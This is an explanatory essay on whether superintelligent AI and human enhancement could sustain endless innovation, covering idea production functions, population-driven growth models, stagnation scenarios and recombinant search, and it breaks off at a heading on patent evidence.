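# Endless Innovation or Stagnation: What Superintelligent Systems and Enhanced Humans Could Achieve in the Long Run

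## What would count as endless innovation, and what as stagnation

Innovation is the invention and adoption of new techniques, products and ways of organising work. It is the main reason people in rich countries live so much better than their ancestors did. Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. Nobody knows whether similar growth could continue for thousands or millions of years. It might not, because the number of people who can do research is limited, each improvement may take more research than the last, and energy, matter and land are finite.

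Two developments might loosen the limits on research. One is superintelligence, meaning AI systems that outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including research. The idea that such a system could build successors better than itself goes back at least to a 1966 remark by the mathematician Irving J. Good, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues quote in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that do AI research at expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that a single leading developer's computers could then sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

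The other development is human enhancement, which means raising people's mental abilities through genetic selection or editing, drugs, or devices linked to the brain. It would work far more slowly, since an enhanced child needs about two decades to become a researcher, while a large AI training run takes a few months.

How fast innovation could go for a time is a separate question from whether it could continue forever. A civilisation might make a thousand years' worth of discoveries in a decade and then hardly any more, while another might make them slowly but never stop.

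### Four long-run paths

A is the level of technology, measured by an index that equals 1 today. The growth rate is the yearly change in A divided by A. This rate can fall while the yearly change rises. For example, if growth slows from 2 per cent at a level of 100 to 1 per cent at a level of 400, the yearly change rises from 2 to 4.

Confusing the level of technology with its growth rate leads to mistakes, especially about enhancement. Jones gives the example of schooling that makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive for each year of study. Twenty years of it might double what a researcher achieves. But if the next generation also studies for twenty years, it will be no more productive than the last. Such schooling raises the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. For growth to stay higher, each generation of researchers would have to surpass the last by a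 similar percentage, indefinitely.

The table shows four paths that A could follow. All of them start at 1 and grow by 2 per cent a year at first.

| Path | Formula (t in years) | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite ceiling | A = 10 − 9e^(−t/450) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Growth without bound at a vanishing rate | A = 1 + 0.02t | 2.0 | 2.8 | 21 |
| Steady exponential growth | A = e^(0.02t) | 2.7 | 6.0 | 485 million |
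| Explosive growth | A = 1/(1 − t/100)² | 4.0 | 100 | no value: infinite at year 100 |

The straight line eventually passes every number, while the path with a ceiling can never pass 10. But after fifty years they are at 2.0 and 1.9, so they would be hard to tell apart even with good data for the whole period.

Linear growth may be a fair description of recent history. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that US productivity, set to 1 in 1947, has since risen by about 0.0245 every year, a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage. The growth rate therefore starts at 2.5 per cent and is half that forty years later, when the level has doubled. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reach the same conclusion with a more formal test in *Is Growth Additive?* However, the yearly increment itself more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. A series of straight lines, each steeper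 than the last, could look much like an exponential over several centuries.

Growth at a vanishing rate also varies widely in speed. *When economic growth is less than exponential* (Groth, Koch and Steger, 2009) describes a family of growth paths with a single number, the "damping coefficient", which measures how quickly the growth rate falls as growth proceeds. A coefficient of zero gives exponential growth, a coefficient of one gives a straight line, and the path approaches a standstill as the coefficient goes to infinity. With a coefficient of 5 and the same initial growth rate of 2 per cent, A reaches 2.5 after a thousand years and takes about a million years to reach 10. This growth has no upper bound, but the civilisation with the ceiling would have better technology for most of that million years.

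Steady exponential growth is the usual benchmark in economics, but Trammell and Korinek (2020) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that basic physics seems to rule out exponential or faster growth that lasts forever. Growth could still follow such a path for some time, until land, energy or some other input runs short.

Explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that it outruns every exponential. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide it into two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. For example, a growth rate of 2 per cent that itself grew by 2 per cent a year would reach about 15 per cent after a century. In a Type II explosion, the level becomes infinite at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. The table's last row is of this type and comes from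 the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with c = 0.02 and ε = 0.5. When A starts at 1, the singularity occurs at 1/(εc), which is year 100. The infinity is not meant literally. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of this equation applied to AI software, reports the interpretation that the singularity marks where the model breaks down.

Some writers use the term "explosive growth" more loosely. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses it for any growth in world output above 30 per cent a year. Exponential growth at a constant rate could also meet that definition.

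Over a long enough period, growth looks explosive too. In the figures Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. History therefore offers some support for linear growth (US productivity since the war), exponential growth (US income per person since the 1870s) and explosive growth (world output over ten thousand years). Which curve fits best depends on the quantity and period chosen, so any projection that extends one of them into the far future depends on that choice.

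### Three meanings of stagnation

A plateau is a lasting state in which technology no longer improves appreciably. It can occur at any level of technology. A civilisation that stops far below what is possible leaves diseases uncured and energy unused that it could have learned to cure and harness. One that stops close to the limits set by physical law has reached technological maturity, and has stopped because little of consequence remains to be found. Whether a plateau is a failure depends mostly on how close it is to those limits, so calling both cases "stagnation" is misleading.

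An economy can settle at a low plateau while there are still ideas to find. Groth and colleagues model an economy with a constant population in which each addition to knowledge helps less than the last in finding the next. If the model's planner values later generations less than the present one, research eventually stops, everyone works in manufacturing, and consumption settles at a fixed level. If the planner values all generations equally, growth can continue forever, though ever more slowly. Both cases have the same technical opportunities and differ only in the planner's patience.

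"Stagnation" has a third use, for growth that continues forever at a falling rate. Philippon rejects this use because, in the additive model, yearly gains in income keep getting larger even as the growth rate of income tends to zero, since people also accumulate capital. Groth and colleagues also criticize economists for treating anything short of exponential growth as a standstill. Davidson, by contrast, calls stagnation "highly plausible" based on models in which growth slows as population growth slows. This forecast of slower progress is compatible with technology improving indefinitely.

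"Endless innovation" is ambiguous in a similar way. In a weak sense, it requires only that technology eventually pass every level, however high, as the straight line does. In a strong sense, the growth rate must also stay above some positive minimum. If physical law sets a ceiling, neither is strictly possible, and the useful questions are how high the ceiling is, how close a civilisation could get to it and how long that would take.

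A growth rate near zero is consistent with all three kinds of stagnation, so a civilisation could not tell from growth statistics alone which kind it was in.

### Ideas, productivity and output

Economists treat ideas differently from other goods because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but somebody needs to write their spreadsheet program only once. Ideas are nonrival even when patents or secrecy keep some people from using them.

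Average income depends on how many ideas exist in total, but on how many machines there are per worker. Suppose a firm builds a second factory identical to its first and staffs it the same way. Output doubles without any new ideas, because both factories can use the same blueprints. If the blueprints also become twice as good, output quadruples. A few extra discoverers, human or artificial, can therefore in principle raise everyone's income.

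Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists mostly rely on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, from The Roots of Progress, describes it as a residual. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and capital receives 30 per cent of income. Capital then accounts for 0.9 points of the growth and labour for 0.7. The remaining 1.4 points are TFP growth.

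TFP is a residual, so it includes whatever the other terms miss. It rises when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, even if nobody has invented anything. It also depends on how labour is measured. Of the two main US series that Philippon uses, one counts only hours, while the other also adjusts for education, so some of what counts as technology in the first counts as better-educated labour in the second. TFP is the best long-run proxy for technology that economists have, but a change of a few tenths of a point may have little to do with invention.

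Knowledge, innovation and output can also grow at different rates. A theorem in number theory or a catalogue of distant galaxies adds to knowledge without changing how anything is made. Innovation can be rapid in one field while the economy grows slowly. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but Jones adds that a human still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call such tasks weak links, because production needs every task and the least productive ones limit total output.

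Superintelligence could face the same problem. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose intelligence explodes while production still requires physical work. The direct effect on output might be modest, unless the AI also sped up innovation in physical tasks.

Output could also grow without innovation. Trammell and Korinek (2023) show, in a later version of their survey, that if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, output could grow exponentially with no change in technology. A civilisation might then grow its economy rapidly by building more copies of the same robot, without any new ideas. Forecasts of explosive economic growth are therefore weak evidence about endless innovation unless the forecasters specify what is growing.

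### The idea production function

Most of the formal work on these questions starts from one equation for how research produces technology, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount of new technology per year. On the right, L is research labour. In the past that meant human scientists and engineers, but the equation works equally well if L includes AI systems, counted by how many human researchers they could replace. The constant δ is a scale factor that reflects influences on research productivity not covered by the other terms.

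The exponent λ accounts for the stepping-on-toes effect, the progress lost when researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles yearly progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4, so doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 1.7, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 180. This loss comes from adding researchers, not from speeding them up. The same researchers thinking and experimenting ten times as fast would make ten times the progress, while ten times as many researchers would make 5.6 times. Fast AI systems therefore have an advantage over a merely larger workforce, provided that their experiments speed up as well. λ can exceed 1 if researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* uses 1.40 as an illustrative value for AI software.

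The fishing-out effect, β, describes how fast proportional gains get harder as technology advances. Suppose a fixed group of researchers improves technology by 2 per cent a year, and the level of technology then doubles from 1 to 2.

- With β = 0, the group still achieves 2 per cent a year, and the yearly addition to A doubles from 0.02 to 0.04.
- With β = 0.5, growth falls to 1.4 per cent. The yearly addition still rises, to 0.028, because past discoveries help with new ones, though not enough to keep up the percentage.
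- With β = 1, growth halves to 1 per cent and the yearly addition stays at 0.02.
- With β = 2.4, the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, growth falls to 0.4 per cent and the addition to less than 0.008.

"Ideas are getting harder to find" can thus mean that percentage gains take more and more effort, which is true whenever β is above 0, or that even equal-sized steps do, which requires β above 1. Many papers write 1−β as φ, so the second condition becomes φ below 0. The value of β varies greatly with the technology. Jones puts it at about 0.2 for the density of computer chips and about 3 for the US economy as a whole.

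The two effects compound. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, restoring the original 2 per cent growth after technology doubles once would take about nine times as many researchers.

Holding the exponents constant is a simplification, and it matters a good deal when L rises by a factor of a million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that λ would fall as the population of AI researchers grew rapidly, because they would first take on the tasks that are easiest to split up, leaving tasks that are harder to share. The equation also includes no ceiling on A, so it cannot by itself settle whether one exists.

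### How far each kind of evidence reaches

Growth theory and its extensions, which model automated research and bottlenecks, can project growth to any date, but only if their equations hold far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Theories of discovery address the supply of ideas directly, but there is little data to test them against. Historical measurement has more data, but it covers a short period compared with the long run. Jones and colleagues found that US productivity figures from 1890 to 1960 were not enough to determine even whether growth was additive or exponential.

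Observing AI systems do research provides the most direct evidence on superintelligence, but it covers only a few years and mostly digital work. Biology provides evidence on how much better human researchers could become, and historical cases provide evidence on whether societies stop innovating while there is still plenty left to discover. Only calculations from physics bear directly on whether innovation could continue for ever. They can set upper limits on energy, matter and computation, but they leave open whether any civilisation would get near those limits. Experts can draw on all of this evidence, but no forecaster has a track record over centuries.

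## Growth theory: how the number of researchers limits progress

Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), explained technological progress as the result of research that firms pay for because they expect to profit from it. Each discovery also helps researchers make later ones. Romer assumed that this help is large enough that a given number of researchers always achieves the same percentage improvement each year, however advanced technology already is. In the idea production function, his model sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so dA/dt = δLA and the growth rate is δL. A fixed number of researchers can therefore sustain exponential growth forever.

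The same equation implies that doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect. Romer concluded that a large population is not enough by itself, because growth depends on the stock of human capital (people's education and skills).

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argues that the scale effect does not fit the record of industrialised countries. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, yet productivity growth had not risen. If Romer's equation were right, growth should have risen from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Young, in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, describes the same pattern across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where research effort increased while growth stagnated or declined.

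Jones kept most of Romer's theory but let β be greater than 0, so that only a growing number of researchers can keep the growth rate up. The long-run growth rate therefore depends on population growth. A research subsidy can raise the level of technology but can't raise the growth rate permanently.

Romer's result holds only if β is exactly zero. If β were 0.1 and growth started at 2 per cent, growth would halve in 500 years with a fixed number of researchers. If β were slightly negative, growth would accelerate towards a finite-time singularity.

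The postwar figures have other possible explanations. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) points out that growth may have stayed flat for temporary reasons, or because statisticians measure technology badly. In either case, β could still be zero. In Young's explanation, a larger market leads firms to develop more varieties of similar products, which spreads researchers more thinly. Growth then depends on the number of researchers per product, and a constant number could sustain exponential growth. Jones's theory and Young's are both consistent with more research and flat growth, so we can't choose between them on that evidence alone.

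### A million years of population growth

Kremer tested the link between people and ideas using population estimates that go back a million years. His model assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology advances faster in a larger population. It also assumes that population grows until income falls back to the level at which population growth stops, so better technology leads to a larger population rather than higher income per person. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

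The data fit this prediction well until about 1960. World population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, then by about 0.04 per cent until the year 1, 0.07 per cent until 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. In Kremer's main regression, population growth is about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and population size accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The early figures are rough estimates from archaeological evidence, but Kremer got similar results with three other sets of estimates, and when he used only the years after 200 BCE.

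Rising seas at the end of the last ice age provided a second test by separating the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island for thousands of years. By 1500 the Old World had almost 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and mainland Australia about 0.03. Their technology followed the same order. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools and had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals.

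This history supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but it is consistent with a wide range of values for β. Technology allowed the population to grow, and more people then produced more technology, so growth could speed up even while ideas were getting harder to find. Kremer calculates that if land earns a third of income and β is 1, population growth would still rise roughly with the two-thirds power of population. With the same land share, a β of 3, the approximate modern figure for the US economy, would have produced no acceleration. With land's share at a tenth, which Kremer considers in a version that includes capital, a β of 3 would still allow considerable acceleration. So either land's share was less than a third, or improvements were easier to find for most of history than they are now.

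Population growth and technological progress no longer reinforce each other. As people became richer, they had fewer children, and world population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Better technology still raises incomes, but it no longer increases the number of researchers by increasing the population.

### Growing, constant and shrinking numbers of researchers

Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of technology, g:

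g = δ L^λ / A^β

Suppose first that the number of researchers, L, grows at a constant rate n. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λn and the bottom at βg, so:

g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 1 per cent, technology grows by about 0.33 per cent a year and doubles roughly every 210 years. Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it. If technology is growing faster than 0.33 per cent a year, A^β rises faster than L^λ and growth slows. Starting from 1 per cent, growth would fall to 0.5 per cent in about 70 years.

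Now suppose that L is constant. Then δL^λ is constant too, and equals g_0 A_0^β, where the zeros mark today's values. Rearranging the equation gives A^(β−1) dA = g_0 A_0^β dt, and integrating both sides gives:

(A/A_0)^β = 1 + βg_0 t

On the growth paths that Groth and colleagues describe, technology grows without bound, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The level of technology rises roughly as time to the power 1/β, where β is the damping coefficient. With β = 3, each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before. If growth starts at 1 per cent a year, the first doubling takes about 230 years, the second about 1,900 and the third about 15,000.

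If L instead shrinks at rate n, the research done each year includes a factor e^(−λnt), and the integral becomes:

(A/A_0)^β = 1 + (βg_0/(λn)) × (1 − e^(−λnt))

The exponential term dies away, so technology approaches a ceiling:

(A_max/A_0)^β = 1 + βg_0/(λn)

With β = 3, initial growth of 1 per cent, λ = 1 and a decline of 0.5 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 7. Its cube root is about 1.9, so technology never reaches twice today's level. The ceiling exists because total future research is finite. A workforce that shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year will do only as much research over its whole future as today's workforce would do in 200 years at its current size.

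The table compares the three cases, with λ = 1, β = 3 and initial growth of 1 per cent. Technology starts at 1.

| Number of researchers | Technology after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1 per cent a year | 1.8 | 40 | Grows by 0.33 per cent a year |
| Constant | 1.6 | 3.1 | No ceiling, but growth tends to zero |
| Shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year | 1.5 | 1.9 | Ceiling of 1.9 |

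After a century, the three paths are still close together. After a thousand years they are far apart, but by then the first requires 22,000 times as many researchers as today. If the share of people doing research stayed the same, world population would have to exceed 100 trillion. Population growth might keep technology growing exponentially for some centuries, but it could not do so forever on one planet.

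### The Empty Planet and the Expanding Cosmos

Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) asks what happens if it shrinks. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. In the United Nations' 2019 figures, which Jones uses, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a group, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. India has since fallen below replacement too. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) write that all population scientists expect world population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today.

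In the third case above, living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. It occurs even in Romer's model, where β is 0. If population falls by 1 per cent a year and income initially grows by 1 per cent, income levels off at 2.7 times its present level. With β at 2 or 3, it levels off at 1.6 to 1.9 times. Romer's theory and Jones's therefore give different results for a constant population, but in both, growth ends if the population keeps shrinking. Young's theory could avoid this result only if the number of products shrank along with the number of researchers.

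Living standards level off because the population keeps shrinking, not because it is small. A small population that stopped shrinking and kept doing research would eventually pass any given level of technology. This assumes that people forget nothing. Jones notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population would fall instead of levelling off.

A shrinking population is unlikely to keep growing richer just because fewer people share its machines and land. Machines wear out at 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, whereas populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent or less, so the number of machines per person would not keep rising. Land lasts longer, but it can't easily replace labour. Jones doubts that a single Robinson Crusoe with the whole Earth's resources would have an extremely high income.

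The alternative is the Expanding Cosmos, in which population, knowledge and income per person all grow exponentially. Jones reaches it by asking how many children people would have if they took everyone's interests into account. Parents care about their own descendants but overlook that a child's ideas may benefit the whole economy, so they have fewer children than would be best. In Jones's numerical example, people left to themselves spend an eighth of their time raising children, and the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. In the best outcome they spend 46 per cent, and the population grows by 1.2 per cent a year. Income per person then grows by 0.43 per cent a year, well below the rate Americans have been used to.

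The most surprising result is that even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet if society adopts it too late. Society reaches the Expanding Cosmos if it adopts the policy while productivity is still growing by more than about 0.1 per cent a year. After that, existing knowledge is so large relative to the number of people that an extra person's ideas add almost nothing and no longer justify the cost of raising more children. The deadline is fairly distant, however, because in Jones's equations productivity growth takes about 240 years to fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent if the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year.

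Jones presents this as a possibility that deserves attention, not as a forecast. The model also leaves out limits on land and other natural resources, which could stop population growth and end the Expanding Cosmos.

### How long stagnation could last

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could last for centuries or even millennia. Only one country needs to restart technological progress at some point to end stagnation, and if many different cultures were trying different things, one would probably succeed. But MacAskill thinks that much of the world already shares a global culture. If that culture or a world government turned against science, there might be no outsiders left to restart growth. *My take on What We Owe the Future* (Lifland, 2022) quotes the main steps of this argument and disputes them.

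A declining population would make a restart harder still, because any society that broke away would have fewer people to do the research. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), a commentary on the book, puts the population at 100 million in 500 years if women everywhere had 1.5 children each. From a peak of around 10 billion, that is a decline of about 0.9 per cent a year. With β = 3 and initial growth of 1 per cent, technology would then level off at about 1.6 times today's level.

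MacAskill adds that even a small chance of a very long stagnation greatly raises the expected length. With a 90 per cent chance of two centuries and a 10 per cent chance of ten thousand years, the expected length is almost 1,200 years. The 10 per cent chance contributes 1,000 of those years, so the argument depends on whether stagnation could last ten thousand years. Lifland puts the chance of it lasting that long or longer at less than 2 per cent, mainly because the whole world would have to stay culturally uniform for millennia, and estimates an expected length of 600 years.

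The number of researchers could also rise for a long time while the population falls, because many people who could do research never get the chance. Kremer suggested in 1993 that China and India produced little research for their size because they were poor, and that people become more productive researchers as their incomes rise. Countries whose populations are still growing may have a lot of this unused talent. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill prefers a forecast in which Nigeria has 791 million people in 2100 and China has 732 million. If better opportunities immediately doubled the number of researchers, and that number then shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, the ceiling in the earlier example would rise from 1.9 to about 2.4.

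A larger share of people could also go into research. In the United States, the share of workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75 per cent, according to Jones (2002). This increase, along with better education, helps explain why the economy grew faster than population growth alone would have allowed. More than 99 per cent of workers were still doing something else, so the share could rise much further. But a tenfold increase would raise the ceiling only to about 3.9, even if the new researchers were as good as the existing ones. Training or enhancement that made each researcher more able by a fixed amount would have a similar effect. Such changes could add a century or more of worthwhile progress, but they would not remove the ceiling.

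Removing it requires the population to stop shrinking. Evolution or culture might stop the decline by favouring groups that have more children. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have averaged more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose that 1 per cent of the world's people belonged to groups growing by 1.5 per cent a year, while everyone else declined by 0.5 per cent. World population would fall for about 175 years, to 55 per cent of its original size, and then start to grow again. Lifland uses this mechanism to argue that population decline is unlikely to last for thousands of years. Selection works this way only if children keep their parents' habits, and MacAskill points out that some high-fertility religious groups have already moved towards the norms of modern secular culture. The groups would also need to produce researchers. Selection therefore seems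 a strong reason to doubt that a decline would last ten thousand years, but a weak reason to doubt that it would last two hundred.

Longer lives might also help. Jones suggests that if medicine reduced mortality to zero, the population could grow despite low fertility. That depends on people continuing to have children throughout their longer lives. If each woman still had only 1.5 children in total, each generation would be three-quarters the size of the last, and the population would level off at four times the size of the first generation. Technology would then have no ceiling, but growth would still slow towards zero.

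If machines could do research, L would no longer depend on the size of the human population. The n in the equations would then be the growth rate of machine researchers, which could stay positive while the human population shrank. This possibility accounts for much of the disagreement between MacAskill, who put the chance of stagnation this century at 35 per cent, and Lifland, who put it at 5 per cent. Lifland gave an 80 per cent chance to AI transforming the economy by 2100, and inferred from MacAskill's other estimates that MacAskill gave it about 33 per cent. These estimates date from 2022, so they do not take into account the research that AI systems have done since.

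## Theories of discovery: could the supply of ideas run out?

Machines could remove the limit that population size sets on the number of researchers, but more researchers help only if there is still something to discover. Economists have studied whether useful ideas could run out by modelling where ideas come from. Philosophers have asked whether science could ever end.

### Combinations of existing ideas

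Many inventions are new combinations of things that already exist. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, better metalworking and a wine press (Jones 2022, *Recipes and Economic Growth*). Suppose existing ideas are ingredients and an invention is a recipe. Each ingredient can be included or left out, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes. With 266, there are about 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on theories of innovation. The US patent office sorts technology into more than 150,000 detailed classes, so the real number of ingredients is far higher than 266.

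If possible recipes are this plentiful, a shortage of them can't be what limits progress. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concludes that the ultimate limit is people's capacity to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones. The essay illustrates this with a society that starts with 100 ideas and finds that one pair in a hundred makes a useful new idea. Testing all 4,950 pairs adds 49 ideas, which the society can then pair with the old ones and with each other. Progress is slow for several rounds and then speeds up sharply, leaving about 150 million pairs to test in the sixth round. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million a year, so from then on progress would depend on how many tests the society could afford.

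When Romer presented similar calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly replied that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. The objection matters because Weitzman's theory gives steady growth only if the share of useful combinations stays constant. If more complex combinations are harder to make work, growth can halt. Because the number of possible recipes is vast, some will always be untested, but they may be no better than what people already have.

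Combination seems to account for much of modern invention. Jones cites a finding that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measured combination more directly in anti-allergic drugs, by breaking each molecule into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that govern its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs recombined known groups, and only 13 per cent introduced a new one. New groups have also become rarer over time, though the data cover only one class of medicines. In Teng's model of the industry, if firms could not recombine, growth would fall by 80 per cent at first and to zero in the long run.

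### Research as repeated draws

To account for the quality of ideas, economists treat research as a series of draws from a probability distribution. Each draw is an attempt at a new technique, and its value is the technique's productivity. People use only the best technique they have found, so a draw matters only if it beats the previous best. Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses this approach to build a theory of growth in which breakthroughs become harder to find as the best technique improves.

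Jones proves that after K draws in such a search, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. If the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the K + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one has a chance of 1/(K + 1). Similarly, if the climate were stable, the chance that today is the hottest day in a thousand would be one in a thousand, whether in a desert or at the South Pole.

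The exact version takes a few more steps. Let T(x) be the chance that a single draw is better than x, and let Z be the best of K draws. Z is no better than x only if all K draws are no better than x, which has this probability:

(1 − T(x))^K

Suppose x is chosen so that T(x) = m/K. The probability becomes (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. For large K, K × T(Z) is therefore a random number that is at least m with probability e^(−m) and has an average of 1. The chance of beating a given record is 1/K multiplied by this random number, which is above 3 in about 5 per cent of cases because the record happens to be unusually low.

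The expected number of records in K draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K, which is roughly the natural logarithm of K plus 0.6. A million draws produce about 14 records and a trillion produce about 28. Whether good ideas are plentiful or nearly exhausted affects the size of the improvements but not their expected number.

### Fat tails, thin tails and ceilings

In Kortum's theory, the distribution has a fat tail, so extremely good techniques are rare but not vanishingly so. The chance that a draw beats x is T(x) = x^(−k), where a higher k means a thinner tail. With k = 3, one record-breaking draw in eight at least doubles the record, and the average one raises it by 50 per cent, however high the record already is. After K draws, the typical record Z satisfies T(Z) = 1/K, which gives Z = K^(1/k). If the number of draws grows by 3 per cent a year and k is 3, technology grows by 1 per cent a year.

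The idea production function follows directly from this case. Suppose that each researcher makes one draw a year, so that dK/dt = L. If A is the record, then K = A^k, and differentiating gives:

dA/dt = (1/k) L A^(1−k)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = k, so the fishing-out effect measures how quickly good ideas become rarer.

Many familiar distributions have thinner tails. The simplest is the exponential distribution, where T(x) = e^(−x) and the typical record is the natural logarithm of K. A record-breaking draw adds 1 to the record on average, which is a 50 per cent improvement when the record is 2 but only 5 per cent when it is 20. If the number of draws grows exponentially, technology rises in a straight line and its growth rate falls towards zero. Philippon found this pattern in US productivity. Progress is slower still with a normal distribution, or bell curve.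 About one draw in six is more than 1 standard deviation above the average, but fewer than one in 3 million are more than 5 standard deviations above it.

With an exponential tail and individual draws, β equals 1 + A, so it rises as technology advances. Any forecast that holds β constant therefore assumes either that the tail is fat or that something offsets its thinness.

Jones proposes that combining ideas allows exponential growth without a fat tail. Suppose researchers add ingredients to a cookbook and learn how good every resulting recipe is. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so N ingredients give K = 2^N recipes. If N grows exponentially, so do the logarithm of K and the quality of the best recipe. Technology then grows at the same rate as N if recipe quality has an exponential tail, and at half that rate if it is normally distributed.

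Combination does not produce steady exponential growth with every distribution. With a fat tail, growth becomes explosive. With the Gompertz distribution, whose tail is thinner than the normal distribution's, growth is only linear. Combination also does not remove the need for more researchers. The number of ingredients, N, grows exponentially in Jones's model because the number of researchers does. Suppose a fixed number of researchers added a fixed number of ingredients each year. Technology would then grow linearly if the distribution had an exponential tail, and more slowly if it were normal.

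The distribution might also have an upper bound. Suppose productivity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. After a million draws, the record is typically about 9.99999, and no further discovery could raise it by more than about 0.0001%. The chance that the next draw sets a new record is still about one in a million, as it would be with a fat tail, so a civilisation could keep breaking records forever while its technology barely improved.

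For each case, the table shows the typical record, which is the level that one draw in K would beat. The units differ between rows, so only values in the same row can be compared.

| Distribution | After 1,000 draws | After a million | After a trillion | If draws grow exponentially | If draws grow combinatorially |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail, k = 3 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | Exponential growth | Explosive growth |
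| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 | Straight line | Exponential growth |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 | Slower than a straight line | Exponential growth |
| Bounded at 10 | 9.99 | 9.99999 | Just under 10 | Ceiling | Ceiling |

Suppose research by superintelligent machines raised the total number of draws from a million to a trillion. Technology would become a hundred times better if the distribution has a fat tail, twice as good if it is exponential, and about 50% better if it is normal. If the distribution is bounded, technology would not noticeably improve.

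### Searching a space that large

Jones's result depends on researchers finding the best of 2^N recipes. If each recipe took a fixed amount of effort to test, they would soon be unable to test them all. An AI that tested recipes a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more ingredients, because 2^20 is about a million. Progress would then slow, because resources for testing can grow exponentially but the number of recipes grows much faster.

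Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, since anyone can dismiss a bad one like chicken ice cream at once. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining most lines of play. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. These examples show that experts can ignore most of a large set of possibilities, but not that they can keep doing so as the set doubles again and again.

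*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which the ability to find useful combinations of ideas weakens as the number of ideas grows, so progress slows but never stops. The three doubt that AI could remove the problem permanently, because any search method eventually faces more combinations than it can handle. AI could still help for a long time, by searching spaces too large for people and by pointing researchers to useful knowledge in other fields. A good scientific theory also helps, by ruling out whole classes of combinations at once. How far superintelligence could extend the limits of search may depend more on whether it finds such theories than on how many combinations it can test.

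### Evidence from patents

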